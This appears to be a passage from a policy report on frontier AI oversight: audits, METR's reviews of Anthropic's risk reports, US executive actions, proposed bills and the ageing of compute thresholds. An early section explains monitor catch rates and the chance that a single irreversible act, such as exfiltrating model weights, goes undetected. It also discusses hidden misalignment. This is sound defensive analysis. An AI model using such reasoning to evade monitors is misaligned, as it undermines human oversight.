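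Use inside the company is harder to examine because it may begin months before government testing. Anthropic's August report covered an unreleased system, "Model 2", as well as Mythos 5. Brundage and colleagues argue that audits should cover internal use, information security and how the company makes decisions. METR tried this on a small scale in early 2026, when it spent a month assessing the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the pilot.

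Evaluators need a list of what the model can reach inside the company, such as the company's code, its computers and the training of later models. They also need to know how well the company would notice misuse of that access. They can measure this by secretly inserting bad actions into the model's work and counting how many the company's monitors catch.

Suppose the monitors catch 90 of 100 planted actions. If a model misbehaved 20 times, the monitors would almost certainly catch it at least once, and the company could investigate. But a single irreversible act, such as sending the weights to an outsider, would have a 10% chance of getting through. Anthropic's report likewise treats reversible and irreversible threats separately. Blocking an irreversible act until a person approves it is safer than relying on monitoring.

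### Checking a company's argument

Tests can't cover everything a model might do inside a company over several months, so developers also write an argument that the remaining risk is low. An outsider can check that argument without running the model.

Anthropic's August 2026 report contains an argument of this kind about misalignment, based on eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, and another is that they are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that shows up everywhere and has escaped notice. To support the second claim, the company cites its experience with earlier models, how it trained these models, its tests of their behaviour, and experiments in which it deliberately trained models badly. It concluded that the risk was low, up from very low in its previous report. Separating the claims helps a reviewer, who can reject the conclusion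 because of a single claim while accepting the other seven.

METR published its assessment in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

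An official who read only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss most of this. If the risk is low because the model's ability is limited, the conclusion may not hold for the next model, even if the company's safeguards stay the same.

The review also had limits. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. A reviewer who sees only the company's document can find a weak step in the argument but can't easily tell what evidence the company left out.

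METR has since had much closer access. Akinai (2026) reports in the Japanese outlet *Nihon Jiji Shimbun* that in October Anthropic began giving six METR staff company computers, desks, and nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, and that it has no veto over their published analysis. The reviewers had extensive private data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. They agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI research. In its earlier review of the February report, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk.

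Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance so that readers can tell such reviews apart. They consider the first level the best of current practice. They recommend the second for the leading developers, and it requires more private information and less reliance on the company's word. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth. The government should therefore report what the reviewers saw and which statements they had to take on trust.

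### Changes that require a retest

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that each finding state its assumptions and lapse automatically when one no longer holds. This also saves evaluators work, because a change usually affects only some of the checks.

More training can change both capabilities and behaviour, so evaluators should then recheck everything except the security of the weights. A new tool, or permission to work much longer on each task, mainly affects capabilities and what the model can do inside the company. A change to the filters affects only the safeguards, as does a newly discovered way around them. Selling the model to a new group of customers without the usual filters leaves its capabilities unchanged but gives more people access to them. After a break-in at the company, evaluators should recheck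 the security of the weights even if nobody has changed the model.

For small changes, evaluators can repeat a short set of tests and go further only if the score rises. This works only if the score has room to rise. GPT-6.2 Astra already succeeds at Zero Energy every time, so an improved version could differ on that range only in speed and cost. Zero Energy took five months to build. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from UK AISI, reports that in February 2026 AISI estimated the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and that later models exceeded that trend. Evaluators who wait until models have beaten one range before starting on the next will therefore probably fall behind.

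## From test results to a release decision

GPT-6.2 Astra broke into UK AISI's hardest practice network in every run, yet OpenAI sells it to the public with safeguards, which may well be the right decision. A test establishes what a model can do, but someone still has to decide how to respond. A government that wants its tests to affect releases should settle the procedure in advance: who decides, which decisions are possible, how long the review lasts, what happens when time runs out, who has to prove what, and how a developer can appeal. In the summer of 2026, the US government held back models from two companies without having published answers to most of these questions.

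### The choices a government has to make

Evaluators should judge what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. An elected official, or a regulator who answers to one, should decide how much danger the public should accept, because that is a political judgement. Separating the two jobs also protects the tests, since evaluators will come under pressure to give good scores if bad ones automatically cancel a launch.

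If officials can only allow a release or ban it, they will probably allow almost everything, since few would ban a popular product over one worrying result. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes a closed list of five outcomes, each with written reasons. The table matches each outcome to a test result that might justify it.

| What the tests found | Decision |
|---|---|
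| The model is below every danger threshold | Release |
| The model is above a threshold, but skilled testers could not get past its safeguards | Release on condition that the safeguards stay in place |
| The model is above a threshold, and its safeguards stop ordinary users but not skilled ones | Release to vetted customers only |
| The results are inconclusive | A delay of fixed length for further tests |
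| The model is above a threshold, and the developer wants to publish its weights | A ban on publishing the weights, under a named law |

The length of the review limits which tests evaluators can run. Most successful runs on UK AISI's hardest network took a day or two, so a month is enough for a thorough cyber test. The laboratory trial with novices took eight weeks, not counting the time to recruit volunteers, so a one-month review could not include one. A government that wants evidence from such a trial has to allow more time or start with an earlier version of the model.

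The rule also has to specify when the evaluation period starts. If it starts when a company announces its plans, the company can use up most of the period by sending the model late. It would be safer to start the period when testers have a working copy with the safeguards off.

The burden of proof matters most when the results are unclear. Suppose a model counts as dangerous if it succeeds at a practice attack in more than 5% of runs, and it fails 30 times in a row. Its true success rate could still be as high as 9.5%, so it may be on either side of the threshold. A rule that the developer must prove safety would delay the model's release, while a rule that the government must prove danger would allow it. Another 29 failures in a row would resolve the question, because the highest plausible rate after 59 is just under 5%.

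One workable way to divide the burden of proof is for the government to show that the model has the dangerous ability, since it runs the tests. The developer must then show that the safeguards hold, since it built them. This division is safe only if the government pays for enough test runs.

De Mooy wants the government to give the developer its evidence and reasoning, with narrow redactions for national security, because a developer can't challenge a decision it doesn't understand. De Mooy also wants the developer to have a way to get the restriction lifted and a right to appeal to a different authority. Appeals have to be fast, because a leading model can be out of date within months and a court case may take longer. The rule should also specify whether a restriction stays in force during an appeal. A restriction on publishing weights should stay in force, because no later ruling could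 get the weights back once they are published.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The order, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gives agencies 60 days to set the classified cyber threshold for a "covered frontier model". The NSA director must consult other officials about the threshold, including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser.

A developer can ask whether its model is covered and give the government up to 30 days' access to it. An earlier draft had asked for up to 90 days, according to Politico, as cited by SiliconANGLE (2026). The developer can also work with the government to choose the trusted partners who get the model next, so that hospitals, banks and other likely targets can strengthen their defences early.

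The order does not define "covered frontier model", as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out. The order only describes how officials will define the term. That definition concerns only cyber abilities, so a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

The order does not allow the government to refuse a release, even if the tests find something alarming, though officials can tell the developer what they found. It says that the section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not use it to sue over a review that ran past 30 days.

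The administration gives an economic reason for making the scheme voluntary. In the order, it credits American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation" and promises to work with companies. There is also a legal reason. De Mooy notes that a president can't create new mandatory rules or penalties by executive order unless Congress has already granted the power.

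According to the Congressional Research Service, a voluntary review could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short to find the problem. The order relies on existing budgets, which makes a review that is too short more likely.

### Anthropic and OpenAI in June and July

The government began intervening in releases before the framework existed. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the public lost access to both, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. De Mooy says the shutdown lasted nineteen days.

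Export controls limit which sensitive goods and technologies may go to foreign countries and foreign nationals. They are a mandatory legal power, separate from the order. In this case they also took a product away from people already using it. De Mooy describes customers discovering without warning that the government could switch off a supplier they depended on, with no published criteria and no defined way to get it back. A hospital or bank in that position needs time to move to another model, so a government that restricts a model after release should have a plan for existing users. It would not need this plan if it had acted before the launch.

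On 26 June, two weeks after the export controls, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners instead of the public. The company wrote that it did so at the government's request and had told the government who the partners were. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said that OpenAI had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model broadly.

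The order is public, and OpenAI confirmed that the government had asked for the limited release, but the account of the government's approval comes from a press report. The Center for American Progress infers that OpenAI agreed because it had taken note of what happened to Anthropic. That is plausible, but OpenAI might also have agreed because it shared the government's concern.

The table compares the order with what happened that summer.

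| Choice | Order 14409 as written | June and July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The NSA director decides which models are covered, and the developer decides on release | The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models, and OpenAI waited for the administration |
| Possible outcomes | Covered or not covered | Suspension, limited release, general release |
| Length | Up to 30 days, before release to trusted partners | 19 days for Anthropic, and 12 days from OpenAI's preview to the reported green light |
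| When time runs out | The developer can go ahead | No published rule |
| Who must prove what | Not stated | No published rule |
| Appeal | No enforceable rights | No published route under the review process |

Neither delay was longer than the 30 days mentioned in the order. But those 30 days are for examining a model before trusted partners get it, while OpenAI's 12 days began when the partners got access. Because the order's limit covers only the earlier stage, the public could have waited six weeks if the government had also used its full 30 days.

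### The secret framework and the September accord

The framework was due by 1 August. It was reportedly finished early that month, but the administration declined to publish it. By mid-October it was still secret. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) wrote that outsiders did not know which models the framework covers or who has access to it. He also asked whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, UK AISI could lose its early access to American models.

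The framework reportedly exempts open-weight models. Without the text, outsiders can't confirm this or learn the reason. The exemption may do little harm while the best open-weight models are less capable than the leading models, but it would be a strange permanent rule, because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

The list of organisations with early access is also unpublished. De Mooy puts their number at roughly 100 and calls the arrangement industrial policy without accountability, because there are no criteria by which researchers and smaller firms could qualify. Early access is valuable both to companies that defend networks and to those that only want a head start on their competitors.

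On 29 September, President Trump and leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. In December, a White House task force set dates for carrying out the accord. Hashim and colleagues report that frontier developers must hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Reuters reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to do so and to form internal safety teams. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so an auditor could start work a month before the standards are set.

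The summer's process depended on what a few officials learned about a model in a few weeks. Auditors may help with this weakness, because they can follow a company for years and check whether it does what it says. But hiring an auditor does not settle who can stop a release or on what grounds.

### Is this licensing?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. The government sets the standard that a model has to meet, influences who gets it early, and has shown that it can delay or reverse a public launch. The think tank warns that, because the rules are secret, a president could favour a company in which his family had invested, give one political party early access to a model before an election, or demand changes to what a model says as a condition of release. These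 abuses are hypothetical, but the think tank takes them seriously because the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, which the Defense Department had been trying to designate a "supply chain risk".

The think tank opposes much of what this administration does, but it concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It objects more to the lack of limits on the power to restrict a model than to the power itself. It wants Congress to give presidents a clear power to restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

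For a company planning a launch, a request from a government that can take its models off the market is not very different from a licence. The administration's answer is that a licence is a permission the law requires, and no law required OpenAI to wait. Another developer could decline to take part and launch its model the next day. This answer became less convincing on 12 June, when the government took one company's models off the market, because any other company that received a request then had to consider what would happen if it refused.

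For everyone else, licensing is much better, because a licensing law would normally set criteria and give a refused applicant some way to appeal. The administration's approach relies on informal pressure, which can delay a model just as long without offering companies either protection.

The order classifies the benchmarking process without explaining why, but there are good reasons to keep parts of it secret. Published test tasks would show attackers which methods the government fears most, and a developer could train a model to fail them. Detailed results could point hackers to unrepaired weaknesses. The order also provides for protecting developers' confidential information, and few developers would volunteer without that protection. None of these reasons applies to the length of a review, the list of possible decisions or the route for an appeal.

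### Publishing the trigger and keeping the tests secret

De Mooy proposes a compromise in which the government publishes what triggers a review but keeps the tests classified. Export controls have worked this way for decades. The government kept its assessment methods secret but published the encryption key lengths and computer hardware performance levels at which products needed approval, so companies could tell whether the rule applied to their products.

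The comparison is weaker for AI because a key length is a design choice that the maker knows exactly, while a model's ability to automate a cyberattack has to be discovered by testing, and two testers may disagree about it. If the government published "can automate a cyberattack" as the trigger but kept every test secret, developers would know which ability was being tested but could not tell whether their model would pass.

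A training compute threshold would give developers certainty but miss some dangerous models, so De Mooy treats it as a screen to use alongside tests of dangerous abilities and checks on how a model changes after training. A government could also publish a few retired test tasks, with the scores that would have led to a review. Developers could then estimate whether their own models would be reviewed, while the current tasks stayed secret.

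The order uses a single term for the trigger and the danger threshold, so officials would have to separate them before they could publish the trigger and keep the threshold classified. For example, they could announce that they want to see any model above a stated amount of compute or a stated score on a public hacking test, and keep secret the exact tasks that decide whether the model is covered.

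The compromise is sound for the trigger, but it leaves too much hidden if officials also keep the danger threshold secret. The public has an interest in knowing how much danger its government will accept. Publishing a threshold such as "a model that lets an unskilled person take over a hospital-sized network" would give an attacker no useful information, and Congress and outside experts could argue about whether it is too strict or too lax. De Mooy also wants yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long it took and what it decided, with prompt public notice of any restriction. People could then notice if one company's models always took longest.

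Some developers will keep their models just below a published trigger, so officials would also need a power like the European Commission's to call in models that the trigger misses.

### A mandatory evaluation that lapses

OpenAI published a different plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, on the day Trump signed the order. It proposes requiring a CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before public release, once the centre has enough staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response. If CAISI did not finish within a period set by law, for whatever reason, the developer could release the model without penalty.

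Letting companies release a model if its evaluation misses the deadline protects them from a slow or hostile regulator, but it also means that some models won't be fully evaluated when evaluators are busiest. Suppose a team needs ten days per model and the law allows 30. If three companies submit models on the same day, the team finishes all three in time. If eight do, five models go on sale without a completed evaluation, and nothing ensures that those five are the safe ones. Companies often respond to each other's launches, so crowded months are likely. A company that expected a bad result could also wait for a crowded month to submit its model.

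In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary that shares its title with OpenAI's plan, Khan (2026) considers the plan's central weakness to be that a company can release a system when there are too few inspectors to check it. Precaution normally means that a product waits until somebody has checked it. Khan also doubts that publicity and later lawsuits are enough for the worst cases, because neither undoes a catastrophe. She acknowledges the value of not putting a single government censor between a company and the public.

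More money would help, and a House draft discussed in June implied about $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times its current budget. But Khan expects shortages of experts, whom AI companies can pay far more, and of secure computers for classified work. More money would fix these shortages slowly, so the rule still needs a better way to handle a missed deadline.

Under the opposite default, a model can't go on sale until the evaluators finish. An understaffed office would then hold up harmless models for months, and a government that disliked a company could delay its models by doing nothing. For this reason, De Mooy wants models to go ahead when the evaluators' time runs out. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead.

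An extension is much cheaper than a ban, so it takes much less suspicion to justify one. Suppose, using invented figures, that each day of delay costs a developer and its customers $10 million, and that a dangerous model would do $50 billion of harm. A 14-day extension would cost $140 million, which is worthwhile if finishing the tests has more than about a 1 in 360 chance of preventing the harm ($140 million divided by $50 billion).

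The two proposals can be combined if the default at the deadline depends on what evaluators already know. Evaluators could run a short automated test in the first few days. If it found nothing worrying, the release would go ahead at the deadline even if the longer tests were unfinished. If it found something, the government would get one fixed-length extension, with written reasons. After that, the release would go ahead unless an official restricted the model under a specific legal power. This would prevent a regulator from blocking a model by staying silent, or a company from escaping a bad first result by waiting.

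Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic proposed a stronger system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. As Khan describes it, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. Two days later, the Commerce Department took similar action against Anthropic's own models, but without the tests and procedures the company had proposed.

### Three bills in Congress

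Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in mid-September that Congress had no consensus and the president still opposed regulation. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that senators were nevertheless negotiating a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws. The three bills now before Congress also provide for blocking dangerous models, but Hashim and colleagues note that none overrides stronger state laws.

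| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models it is aimed at | Foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations (July text) | Advanced AI models | Frontier models |
| Who examines them | Private verification organisations | Private verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Binding federal safety standards | No (revised version) | Yes, through a licence | Yes |
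| Who decides on release | The developer, unless the government steps in | The government, which must approve each release | The developer, if the model meets the standards and the Commerce Secretary does not block it |

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the three. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who worked on it with him, has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

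In the July text of the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer's duties depend largely on how the bill defines its size. The heaviest duties fall on "very large" developers, which have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the past three years. Only they need an outside assessment by a verification organisation. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending, has to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor each year to check that it follows it. Each category requires both the revenue and the spending, so a laboratory that had spent $8 billion and earned $40 million would fall into neither, however dangerous its model. Like all frontier developers, it would still have to publish a report on each new model.

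The bill's definition of catastrophic risk resembles California's, with the same thresholds for deaths and damage, but makes one improvement on the state laws by adding cyber weapons to the list of weapons that a model might help someone build or use. The definition could therefore cover an attack on hospitals by an unskilled gang following a model's instructions, even though people directed the attack throughout, provided the model's help was not publicly available elsewhere.

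Under the July text, a company's precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh the expected harm from a catastrophe. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $30 billion and a 2% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is $20 billion, so the model passes. The people who would suffer may not be the ones who benefit, and the developer is likely to supply the estimate of the benefits. A fixed limit on the probability of disaster, like those for aircraft and nuclear plants, would not allow the benefits to offset the risk.

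The verification organisations assess a company's framework, management and precautions, which is different from testing each model before release. The bill gives them a reason to be strict, because an organisation can lose its licence if models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected. It keeps its licence if it reported the problem and recommended a proper remedy, but the developer ignored the advice.

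The July text also lets the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders that suspend or restrict a model, including its use inside the company, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. The post criticizes the bill for relying heavily on a new Under Secretary of Commerce while doing little to establish an office for that person to run. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the same text, welcomes its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, down from 15 days in an earlier draft. But it objects that the government would see a great deal and could act only on large events. For ordinary violations, the bill relies on fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Representative Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

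Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would give the government the clearest power over releases, because a company would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If so, it would at least give the practice a legal basis. But the regulator could block a release by not acting, so the deadline and the appeal matter more under this bill than under the other two.

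Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a draft two weeks later. Because Maloy is a Republican, the bill is the only one of the three proposals with formal support from both parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The bill is also the only one of the three in which the government does the testing itself, both before companies use models internally and before outsiders get them. CAISI could also require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow and to keep a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

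This is the best of the three designs for pre-release evaluation, because it brings testing forward to when a model first gets access to a company's own computers. It also needs the most government staff and would start slowly. The emergency power would apply almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months. Until then, the Commerce Secretary could halt a model but would have no federal standard to measure it against. If the length of cyber tasks that models can handle kept doubling every 4.7 months, the rate UK AISI estimated in February, it would increase about 14-fold over those 18 months.

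None of the three is close to becoming law. Bills expire if the current Congress does not pass them by early January, and their sponsors will then have to reintroduce them.

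## Keeping the definition current

Any numerical threshold in a legal definition of dangerous AI starts to become outdated immediately. Developers learn to train equally capable models with less computation, and models become too capable for existing tests to measure well. A government therefore has to decide in advance who may change the definition and what evidence they need to do so.

### How fast a compute threshold ages

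Suppose that training a model with a certain dangerous ability takes 10^26 operations today, the threshold in California's SB 53, and that the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year. Three years later, a developer needs:

10^26 ÷ 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 operations

That is below even the EU's threshold of 10^25, so both compute thresholds would miss a model as dangerous as the original.

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study that used data up to 2023 and covered only pre-training. Its lead author, Anson Ho, reviewed newer evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* in February 2026. His best guess, which also accounts for later training, is that the compute needed falls tenfold each year, with an 80% confidence range of twofold to fiftyfold. At the tenfold rate, training a system with the dangerous ability would take 10^23 operations after three years. A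 hundred chips could do that in about a month if each performed 4 × 10^14 operations a second.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Operations needed after three years | Time until the EU threshold misses the ability |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 2.4 × 10^25 | 4.9 years |
| 2 times | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 years |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| 10 times | 10^23 | 1 year |
| 50 times | 8 × 10^20 | 7 months |

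The lowest rate in the table comes from Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, which excluded some ways of saving compute by holding the training data and model size fixed. At the other extreme, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) found that the compute later developers needed to match earlier models fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025. This kind of progress is the most relevant to a danger threshold because it determines how soon a smaller or less careful company can afford to build a system with a known dangerous ability.

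The calculations above may overstate how far the requirement falls. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives evidence that two changes in model design and training could account for most of the gains between 2017 and 2023, and that both help large training runs more than small ones. In one comparison described by Epoch AI, a modern design cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 in a tiny run and 26 in a run thirty times larger. If that pattern holds, each further advance will save less for developers with little compute.

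AI progress could also speed up. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, modelled whether AI's contribution to AI research could make progress keep accelerating without more chips or researchers, and found that it did in 49% of the simulations. The rate of efficiency gains explained more of the uncertainty about that result than all the other inputs combined.

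Nobody knows reliably how fast the training compute needed for the ability is falling, but even if it only halved each year, it would drop below the EU threshold in little over three years. If it fell tenfold each year, a threshold that officials review annually could be ten times too high by the next review.

### Definitions that follow the best models

A definition relative to the best models updates automatically, but it stops covering models that are still dangerous. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index. Its *AI software progress* reports that GPT-6 Astra led the index in September 2026 with a score of 166. Its *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the best score has been rising by 14 points a year.

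Suppose a rule covers every model within 10 points of the best. In September 2026, it covers a model that scores 160. A year later, the best model scores about 180, and another company releases a model that scores 160. The rule does not cover this new model, although it can do the same harm as the earlier one.

An ability can become less dangerous if defences improve. Software makers can use the same models to find and repair flaws, so a model with the hacking skill of 2026 might do less damage in 2028. Officials can check this by repeating the test on an up-to-date network, but not by comparing the model's score with its rivals' scores. Better software does not reduce the danger from a model that could help someone make a pathogen.

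A compute threshold can't both cover only the largest training runs and keep covering the same ability. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train leading language models grows fivefold a year, so a threshold meant to cover only the largest runs would have to rise at that rate. A threshold meant to cover a fixed ability would have to fall, perhaps tenfold a year. If the two started at the same level, the first would be perhaps 50 times higher than the second after one year.

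The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have CAISI maintain a "dynamic definition" based on the relevant abilities, and it also wants the category to stay relatively small. These aims will conflict if many developers learn to build dangerous models, because a small category would then exclude some of those models.

The May 2024 version of California's SB 1047 had a better solution. Its performance test compared a new model with one trained using more than 10^26 operations "in 2024". The date fixed the level of ability, so the clause would have kept covering models at that level, however little computing power they later took to train.

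### Ways to update a definition

Legislators can change the definition themselves, let officials change it, or write a rule that changes it automatically. The table gives a rough judgement of each method.

| Method | Speed | Predictability for developers | Exposure to lobbying | Legal limits on delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New legislation | Slow | High between changes | High | None |
| EU delegated act | Fairly fast | Medium | Medium | Covers thresholds and benchmarks only |
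| SB 53's yearly review | Slow, since legislators must act on it | High | High | None |
| US agency rule | Months to years | Medium | Medium | Needs clear authority from Congress |
| Automatic index | Immediate | Very high | High when legislators choose the formula, then low | Few |
| Expiry date | Fixed in advance | Low as the date approaches | High as the date approaches | None |
| Harm standard in law, numbers in guidance | Fast | Low to medium | Medium, and harder to see | Courts need not follow the guidance |

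Article 51(3) of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission amend the compute threshold and add benchmarks by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, as algorithms and hardware improve. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Commission can do this without full approval from the European Parliament. Under SB 53, a state department only recommends changes each year. Its recommendations still put evidence on the record, but opponents can defeat them by persuading legislators to do nothing.

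A US agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, take comments, answer them, and wait 30 to 60 days after publishing the final rule. According to *Legal Considerations*, reaching a final rule takes several months to several years, and White House review of economically significant rules typically adds several months. Comments make lobbying visible and can correct mistakes. Congress can shorten the process by setting a deadline or limiting the comment period.

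The Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision made it riskier for agencies to rely on vague authority. In 2010 the Energy Department defined a "small electric motor" as one of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that a motor above 1 horsepower was not small. The court found the statute ambiguous and accepted the department's reading because it was reasonable. After *Loper Bright*, a court would choose the better reading itself. If an agency used SB 1047's "in 2024" clause to set a new compute figure each year, a court could reject its reading unless the law clearly gave the agency that job.

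Authority can also be too narrow. If a law lets an agency change only the amount of compute, the agency may be unable to switch to another measure when compute is no longer useful. Very broad authority is legally risky because the Supreme Court limits how far Congress can hand policy decisions to agencies. The law would be more likely to hold up in court if Congress named the harms and abilities itself and expressly let the agency set the numbers and replace the measure.

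An automatic index would avoid these delays, but legislators would have to choose a rate. If they cut the threshold by a factor of three each year while the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of ten, the threshold would be 37 times too high after three years. If the compute needed fell by a factor of only 1.6 each year, the threshold would be almost seven times too low after three years and would send many harmless models for testing.

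Al Ramiah and colleagues, who want to stop large training runs altogether, suggest a better way to adjust the threshold. An expert panel would revise it when a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than earlier models needed, so the change would rest on something officials can observe instead of a forecast. Officials should not extrapolate a rate of progress from these observations, however. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. Projected over a year, that would be an absurd 240-million-fold gain. A regulator should conclude only that roughly a fifth of the compute was enough to reach that level of performance.

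Expiry dates force legislators to revisit a definition, but they also make it easy for opponents to end it by blocking its renewal. The final version of SB 1047 avoided this problem. A state agency was due to replace the bill's compute figures on 1 January 2027, but the original figures would have stayed in force until it did, so a missed deadline would have left the state with outdated figures rather than none.

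If the law sets a broad harm standard, the technical numbers would be safer in binding rules that the law expressly authorises, with a yearly deadline for review, than in guidance. Putting the numbers in guidance gives officials the most freedom, and President Biden's 2023 order came close to this approach by telling the Commerce Department to set and regularly update the technical conditions for reporting. But developers can't plan around guidance that officials may change at any time, and courts follow it only if they find it persuasive.

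### The limit on computer exports

The United States has already tried to regulate a fast-moving technology with a performance threshold. In the 1990s it required licences to export powerful computers to countries such as China and Russia, which could use them to design weapons. The rules measured a computer's power in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

The limit rose nearly a thousandfold in seven revisions between 1993 and January 2002, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002). GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, audits the government for Congress. The table shows the main limits for China, Russia and similar countries.

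| Date | Limit above which an exporter needed a licence |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops, a new measure |

The 1996 and August 2000 figures come from GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000), and the January 2001 figure from the Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001). After January 1996, the government did not announce another increase until July 1999, but it then announced five in two and a half years. Exporters also had to notify the government before certain sales. The August 2000 increase in the threshold for these notices was not due to take effect until February 2001, after the president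 had announced the next increase.

A 1998 law required the president to justify each increase in a report to Congress covering whether other countries sold such computers, what military uses the computers had, and how those uses would affect national security. When GAO examined the case for the 2002 increase, it found that the change had started with a letter from an industry group. The president's report predicted that computers at the new limit would be widely available by early 2002 and named ten companies. By May, only one of them was making such a machine.

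The Commerce Department had not done its own study of foreign supply, and senior officials told GAO that they lacked the resources. The president's report also contained little about military uses, although an Energy Department report had concluded that computers of 10,000 MTOPS would significantly help China's nuclear weapons designers. The new limit was 19 times that level. Commerce disagreed with GAO and said its review had been thorough.

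In 2000, GAO reported that people could link ordinary, uncontrolled computers into clusters of up to 70,000 MTOPS, while the limit for a single machine was 28,000. Government and industry experts agreed that MTOPS was no longer a valid way to decide which computers needed a licence. Yet in 2002 Commerce told GAO that it could not replace MTOPS without a change in the law.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* introduced the replacement in April 2006. The new formula counted only high-precision arithmetic and gave specialised vector processors three times as much weight as ordinary ones, because vector machines mattered more for national security. To convert some of the old limits, officials found a chip whose old score matched the limit, calculated its score under the new formula and rounded up. They also found that a linked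 limit elsewhere in the regulations had been "repeatedly overlooked" while the main limit rose.

The new measure also needed updating. Governments agreed in December 2009 to raise its limit, but the president did not send Congress the required report until February 2011, according to the official summary in Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*.

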